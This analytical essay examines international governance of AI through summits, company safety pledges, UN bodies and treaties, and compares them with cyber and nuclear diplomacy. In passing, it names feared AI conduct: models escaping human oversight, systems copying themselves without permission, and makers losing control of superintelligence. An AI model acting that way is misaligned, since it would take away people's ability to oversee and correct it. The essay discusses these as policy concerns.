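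States have a worse record of following the norms. In December 2015, months after experts from Russia, the United States and 18 other countries had agreed on them, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine. Britain and the United States later blamed Russian military intelligence. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of power, water and transport companies so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. China, which also had an expert in the 2015 group, denied the accusation.

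Devanny (2025), in *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?*, concludes that the norms are either obvious or "routinely flouted". He thinks cybercrime and the planting of hidden access in infrastructure have both become worse since 2015, and that publicly blaming the culprits has done little to deter them. One reason he gives is that diplomats speak for only one part of a government. Intelligence agencies and armed forces have their own plans and may pay little attention to what the foreign ministry has signed.

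Supporters of the norms have reasonable replies, but none shows that the norms have changed what any major cyber power does. One is that nobody knows how many attacks governments decided against. Another is the political scientist Martha Finnemore's view, which Devanny himself quotes, that norms manage a chronic problem rather than cure it. The norms also give victims an agreed standard to cite when they impose sanctions. The clearest benefit of the UN talks has been practical help for countries with weak defences, and Devanny warns that Britain and the United States are cutting their spending on it.

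### Invitations, secretariats and promises that others can check

The Americans kept the guest list for the nuclear summits short because they thought almost 200 leaders would be too many to achieve anything. They picked countries from every region, with different views on nuclear weapons, so that the rest of the world would be more likely to accept the results. Some of the countries left out resented it, which later made the subject harder to raise at the IAEA. Holgate attributes the IAEA's disappointing meeting in December 2016 less to its larger membership than to ministers and ambassadors replacing presidents, which let delegations return to their usual disputes over money and disarmament. The delegations that argued there were largely the ones that had been most active at the summits.

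The UN's experience with cyberspace also suggests that limiting the number of countries does not guarantee success. Two of the six small expert groups failed, while both groups open to all countries succeeded. The open groups could build on earlier texts. The small ones always included the great powers, whose disagreements were the main obstacle. Leaving a country out works best when the promises do not depend on it. Other countries could remove highly enriched uranium from their research reactors without Iran or North Korea, but a promise not to attack power stations is worth little without the states that have the best hackers.

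Neither the nuclear summits nor the G7 had a permanent secretariat. The G7 has managed without one for fifty years because a different member takes over the work each year and its leaders have never decided to stop meeting. Once the nuclear summits ended, no official had the full-time job of following up on governments' promises. The five organisations that inherited the work already had other priorities. Funding was also uncertain, because governments can stop voluntary payments if they lose interest. In 2016 the IAEA received €47.5 million in voluntary contributions for nuclear security, compared with €5.4 million from its regular budget, according to Kutchesfahani and colleagues.

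The cyber talks have the opposite weakness, because UN staff can keep the Global Mechanism going indefinitely but cannot make it decide anything, since it works by consensus. Even the staff's modest role can draw objections, as when Russia complained that the UN's disarmament office had steered the choice of chair. Outside experts also have limited access. Many private groups can take part only if no state objects, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *UN global mechanism on cybersecurity*.

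Specific pledges make up for some of this, because journalists and researchers can check them without anyone's permission. Before the Seoul summit, governments rejected a common form for reporting on their nuclear pledges. More than 90 percent of them still published reports in 2012 and 2014, but they chose their own formats, which made the reports hard to compare. Cann and colleagues point out that the negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement used the same system of national pledges but added detailed rules for reporting.

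Governments do not always keep precise promises. The G7's minerals roadmap failed, although its precision made the failure easy to see. Precision helps less when governments can hide what they do. The norm against damaging critical infrastructure is fairly clear, and everyone can see a blackout, but investigators may need years to establish who caused it, and the accused government can still deny it. Ukraine's pledge avoided these problems because it named the material and the year, concerned only Ukraine's own territory, and allowed inspectors to confirm that the material was gone.

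## The AI summits and United Nations talks since 2023

Since November 2023, governments have held a series of summits on artificial intelligence that resemble the nuclear security summits. AI companies also attend, and some make their own promises.

| Summit | Participants | Who endorsed the text | Who did not | Main products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Park, Britain** (November 2023) | 28 countries, the EU and companies | All 28 countries and the EU | – | An international scientific report and the first national AI safety institutes |
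| **Seoul** (May 2024) | A smaller, partly online "mini summit" | Leaders' text: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers' text: 27 and the EU | China | Safety promises by companies and a plan for a network of institutes |
| **Paris** (February 2025) | Over 100 countries | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, Britain | A public-interest AI platform and a coalition on AI's environmental impact |
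| **New Delhi** (February 2026) | About 118 countries | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agency | No major AI power | A charter on access to AI and milder promises by companies |
| **Geneva** (21–22 June 2027) | Planned | – | – | – |

Published counts of the signatories differ. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the EU, and New Zealand joined a year later. The two Seoul texts are easy to confuse because leaders agreed one and a larger group of ministers signed the other a day later, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). For Paris, the Canadian Prime Minister's list (2025) has 60 names, while CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* gives 61.

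Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined the New Delhi Declaration after the summit, raising the Indian technology ministry's count of endorsements from 88 on 21 February to 91, according to Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 endorsers, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. Two of the 91 endorsers are organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

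### A series run by its hosts

The summits have no charter, no membership rules and no permanent secretariat. The host decides whom to invite and what to discuss, so the subject has changed with each host.

Britain held the first summit as a closed meeting on the dangers of *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". South Korea and Britain ran the second summit together and added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* says there is some merit in the complaint that this diluted what had made the first summit distinctive. The ministers in Seoul still named two specific dangers: models that help terrorists make chemical or biological weapons, and models that escape human oversight.

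France, with India as co-chair, widened the agenda to work, culture and energy. Safety became part of "Trust", one of several themes, according to GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*. India then organised its declaration around seven "chakras", or pillars, such as access to AI and the use of AI in science. The declaration does not contain the word "safety" and uses "voluntary" ten times.

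As the texts required less of signatories, more countries signed them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect this, though the guest lists also grew. This does not fully explain why the United States refused the Paris statement but endorsed the New Delhi one, because the Paris statement also required little. A likelier reason is that signatories in Paris committed to starting UN talks on AI governance, which the New Delhi declaration does not mention. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the American government may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance. Britain refused to sign in Paris for a different reason, which a spokesperson described as the statement's lack of "practical clarity on global governance".

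### Should the summits focus on the most dangerous systems?

In January 2025, before the Paris summit, a group led from Oxford University's Martin School judged the series a success in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025). They credited the first two summits with filling a gap that the G7, OECD and UN had left, meeting regularly without a formal structure, and getting governments and companies to act. They worried that the series depended too much on each host's skill and would lose its focus.

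Their main proposal was to split the summits into two tracks. In the first, the EU and fifteen countries, including the United States and China, would discuss the governance of advanced AI, with the leading companies taking part. These members were chosen for their AI industry, expertise or regulation. In the second, a much larger group would discuss how to use AI in the public interest. The past, present and next hosts would plan together, a small permanent staff would keep track of promises, and technical meetings would take place between summits.

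In July 2026, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues gave a less favourable assessment in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. They welcomed the growth in participation and the announcement of hosts through 2028, which provides the advance notice they had asked for. But the series still had an ad hoc secretariat and an agenda set by the host, which they thought limited its long-term effect on policy. They again proposed the two tracks.

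Some of the authors had a stake in the early summits. Yoshua Bengio, for example, chairs the scientific report commissioned at the Bletchley summit. But their concern about continuity is well founded, because the nuclear security pledges lost momentum once nobody was working full-time to follow them up.

Hosts and campaigners have a reasonable case for the broader agenda. Most countries have no company that trains frontier models, so a summit about controlling such models offers them little to do. Many fear that they will be shut out of AI, or that it will not work in their languages. According to Brookings, S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's technology ministry, described opening the New Delhi summit to 300,000 people as a deliberate effort to democratise it. New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, presented the declaration as progress towards "AI for All". Partnership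 on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups, argued in *Building Momentum* that the talks need people from the whole chain between developers and users.

Hosts also have commercial reasons for holding a summit. France announced investment promises of more than €109 billion at its summit, and India announced more than $250 billion for infrastructure. These promises helped to justify the expense of hosting, but they made it awkward for hosts to focus the discussions on reasons to slow AI development.

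The new projects also involve far fewer countries than attended the summits. Organiser's *Strategic outcomes of the India AI Summit* (2026) reports that 22 countries signed the Indian charter on access to AI. Only ten of the 91 partners in the Paris coalition on AI and the environment were countries, according to the French ecology ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025).

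Switzerland seems to want both agendas at the 2027 Geneva summit. The summit's motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and Switzerland has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out its aims, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026). Gianotti knows how to run an organisation with many member governments, but the summit has a planned budget of only about six million francs and no staff who will stay on after it ends.

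### What companies promised in Seoul, and what they did

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the most specific result of the summits. Sixteen companies made them in Seoul, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), and the total later rose to twenty. Each company promised to assess the risks of its models, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and publish a framework explaining how it would stay below them. It also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not stay below the thresholds. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025.

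*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published a safety framework nine months after that deadline. The other twelve, or 60 percent, had done so. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so it can account for at most nine of the twelve. Some of those nine came from companies outside the small group that usually leads on safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites frameworks from Amazon, South Korea's NAVER and G42 of Abu Dhabi.

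A published framework may still be weak. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54 percent, so most could have done much better without inventing anything. Low scores are natural in such a young industry, but Stelling and colleagues also found many promises too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them.

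It is even harder to find out whether companies follow their own frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) found that compliance often remained unclear, although Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), from the American think tank IAPS, reported that several signatories had still not published a framework and that their record on transparency and outside testing was uneven.

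Companies can easily meet the promise formally, because each sets its own thresholds and can set them high or raise them when a model comes close. In Seoul, ministers said they would work with companies to identify common thresholds and aimed to have proposals ready before Paris. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and does not mention the proposals.

Governments have made more progress on testing. Four developers agreed at Bletchley to let government testers examine models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three had not yet given the British institute access. American testers signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI later that year, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. These agreements are voluntary, and neither the public nor other governments can easily see the results.

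The Seoul promises may matter most through the laws that followed them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on them, and California now requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. This resembles what happened after Asilomar, when a funder turned scientists' advice into rules with penalties. Companies have added little to the promises themselves. In New Delhi, thirteen of them promised to share anonymised information about how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages, which is useful but does not limit what a company may build.

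### Safety institutes and a shared account of the risks

Britain launched the first government institute for testing advanced AI around the time of the Bletchley summit, and the United States soon followed. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to link such institutes in a network, which began work in San Francisco in November 2024. By January 2025 it had ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU's AI Office. China was not a member, and Velasco and colleagues warned that relying heavily on the network could make China feel excluded from the summits as well.

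The institutes survived a change in political priorities partly by changing their names. In 2025 Britain's became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That December the network dropped "safety" from its name. It now describes its work as measurement and evaluation, and it cannot stop a company from releasing a model. Brookings reported in March 2026 that the American centre still convened the network. The network may have outlasted the agreement on safety that created it because testers can compare methods whatever their governments think of regulation.

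The scientific report has had a clearer influence. Bengio and a large group of experts published an interim version for the Seoul summit, the first full report before the Paris summit and a second in February 2026. The reports cover what researchers know about general-purpose AI, where researchers disagree and which tests are unreliable. Bengio presented the second report, including its evidence on severe risks, at the New Delhi summit, but the summit's declaration did not mention those risks.

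Some governments have used the report. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private discussion among experts and officials in July 2026. Participants observed that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) now appear in Chinese AI law. California's rules on reporting AI incidents also draw on the report. Common categories make it easier for officials to discuss the same problem, though they do not commit China and California to the same limits.

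### The UN's panel and its Global Dialogue

In September 2024, UN members promised in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions, who serve for three years. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

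Bengio chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. In its first report, the panel estimated that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. The panel warned that it may be too late to act on a danger by the time the evidence for it is clear.

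The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. Their caution may help keep governments that disagree about regulation in the same process. But Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the report did not establish the panel's independence.

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN members could take part, and people from more than 170 countries came, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The co-chairs were Rein Tammsaar of Estonia and Egriselda López of El Salvador, who also chairs the UN's new forum on cybersecurity. Delegates discussed AI's opportunities, unequal access, safety and human rights, but they had no mandate to negotiate an agreement.

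Over six months of preparation, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put help with skills and infrastructure first, while most other groups put safety first. The wider agenda of the later summits therefore reflects the preferences of many governments, not just those of France and India. A UN majority pushed for the nuclear ban, but given these priorities, one may not push for limits on AI.

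Tanner and colleagues report that some participants in the July meeting saw it as the first real opportunity for poorer countries to shape the subject, while others found it abstract. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027, although the panel's mandate runs longer. Unless members extend the dialogue, the panel will still be writing annual reports when there are no more sessions to discuss them.

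### The Council of Europe's binding convention

One international agreement on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, is legally binding in form. It opened for signature in September 2024. All 46 Council members took part in the talks, along with the EU and eleven other countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan but not China. The ten signatories on the first day included the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU.

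Parties must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess the risks, provide a way to complain and, in some cases, tell people that they are dealing with a machine. They must also consider whether to ban uses they think are incompatible with human rights, but the convention itself does not ban any.

The convention exempts much of what worries people about frontier AI. It does not apply to national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It generally excludes research on unreleased systems, unless testing them could affect people's rights. Each party can choose whether to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or address the risks through other measures. Negotiators added this choice largely to keep the United States and some other non-European countries in the talks.

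The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three by members of the Council of Europe. A year after it opened, more than a dozen governments had signed and none had ratified. This was partly because parliaments are slow, but the EU also already had a stricter AI law, so ratifying was not urgent there, and the American government that signed in 2024 lost power four months later. Like the Oviedo Convention, this one will probably have the most effect in countries with weak laws. It shows that governments can agree on an AI treaty if they leave out military uses and let each party decide how strictly to bind its companies.

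### Summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of meetings on the responsible use of AI by armed forces. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action in The Hague in February 2023. A second meeting, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed "blueprint", under which humans should stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. About 60 countries endorsed it, but China did not. In February 2026, 85 countries attended a third meeting in A Coruña, Spain, but only 35 accepted its list of principles, and the United States and China were not among them.

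Support for the military texts fell in the same month that the New Delhi declaration set a record. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, because governments want responsible limits but fear falling behind rivals that do not accept them. Strained relations between the United States and its allies early in 2026 may also have reduced support.

The United States has its own declaration on military AI, which more than 50 countries have endorsed since 2023. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to agree on because neither government wanted to hand that decision to a machine. American policy has since moved towards faster adoption of AI. In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump ordered an update of the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, the subject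 of the CCW talks. He also told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

### What the United States and China want

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the New Delhi summit that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI. The US government prefers to sell American chips and models to countries that want some control over their own AI. It sent only a working-level official to speak at the UN dialogue in July. A few days earlier, in Washington, it had won support from 34 other countries for a statement in favour of AI-led growth. Pax Silica, its initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories by then.

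In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before release. The order explicitly rules out compulsory licences. The United States therefore wants to know early what new models can do, but does not want an international body to have a say over them.

China supports a leading role for the UN but is also building its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai. No Western countries and few African ones took part. China presents it as a way to help other countries develop AI rather than an exclusive club. Some participants in the July discussion dismissed it as being for show and thought that China's freely downloadable models had helped poorer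 countries more than its diplomacy had.

Neither the United States nor China has offered to restrict its most capable models in return for similar restraint by the other. Supporting global governance requires China to give up little as long as the talks concern access and development, and because the United States is opposed, China has not had to show how much it would agree to. Some experts think Chinese officials will take catastrophic risks seriously only once they see evidence of human-level AI, while others think recent American releases have already begun to change their minds.

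Participants in the July discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the two powers cooperated on something specific. They suggested joint responses to incidents with downloadable models, or reports on AI risks to the financial system. Such an agreement would not address the race, but it would give officials on both sides some practice in reporting accidents to each other.

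### Calls for red lines and for a ban on superintelligence

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of government, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on *red lines* for AI, meaning uses of AI and capabilities of AI systems that should never be allowed. Examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and building systems that can copy themselves without human permission. Maria Ressa announced the appeal at the UN, and Yoshua Bengio signed it. Weeks before the deadline, governments had not agreed on a list of red lines.

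In October 2025, a second appeal went further. The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing *superintelligence*, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and public figures from the American left and right. States have not taken up the proposal in treaty talks.

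Supporters argue that nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than its makers, and that a mistake might be impossible to correct. They do not expect companies to stop on their own, since each fears a competitor would carry on. Time may also be short. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in New Delhi that early forms of superintelligence could be "a couple of years away".

Opponents reply that nobody can define superintelligence precisely enough to ban it, and that a ban could delay cures and other benefits for years. They also think enforcement would require a world authority with dangerous powers, or would bind only honest countries. Altman has instead proposed international oversight by a body like the IAEA. Such a body would still need inspectors and access to data centres, so it would face many of the same verification problems as a ban, though its members could keep developing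 the technology.

The narrower red lines avoid some of these objections. A government can promise not to connect AI to its nuclear launch system without defining intelligence. Limits on what a model can do are harder, because developers may discover an ability only after training it.

Much of the disagreement over superintelligence is about how likely its makers are to lose control of it. Suppose two rival powers could each build it. If neither does, each gets zero. If its makers keep control, a power that builds it alone gains 10 units and the other loses 5, while neither gains if both build it. If its makers lose control, both powers lose 100, whoever built it.

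| Chance of losing control | If the rival holds back | If the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Build: 4.5. Hold back: 0 | Build: −5. Hold back: −9.75 |
| 20% | Build: −12. Hold back: 0 | Build: −20. Hold back: −24 |

At 5 percent, each power does better by building, regardless of what the other does, as in Barrett's prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, each prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will. In this example, a ban that both sides could verify would be in each government's own interest above about 9 percent, but either would be tempted to cheat below that. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why two governments could read the same scientific report and draw opposite conclusions about a treaty. It also shows why a government convinced of the danger might keep building if it cannot tell whether its rival has stopped.
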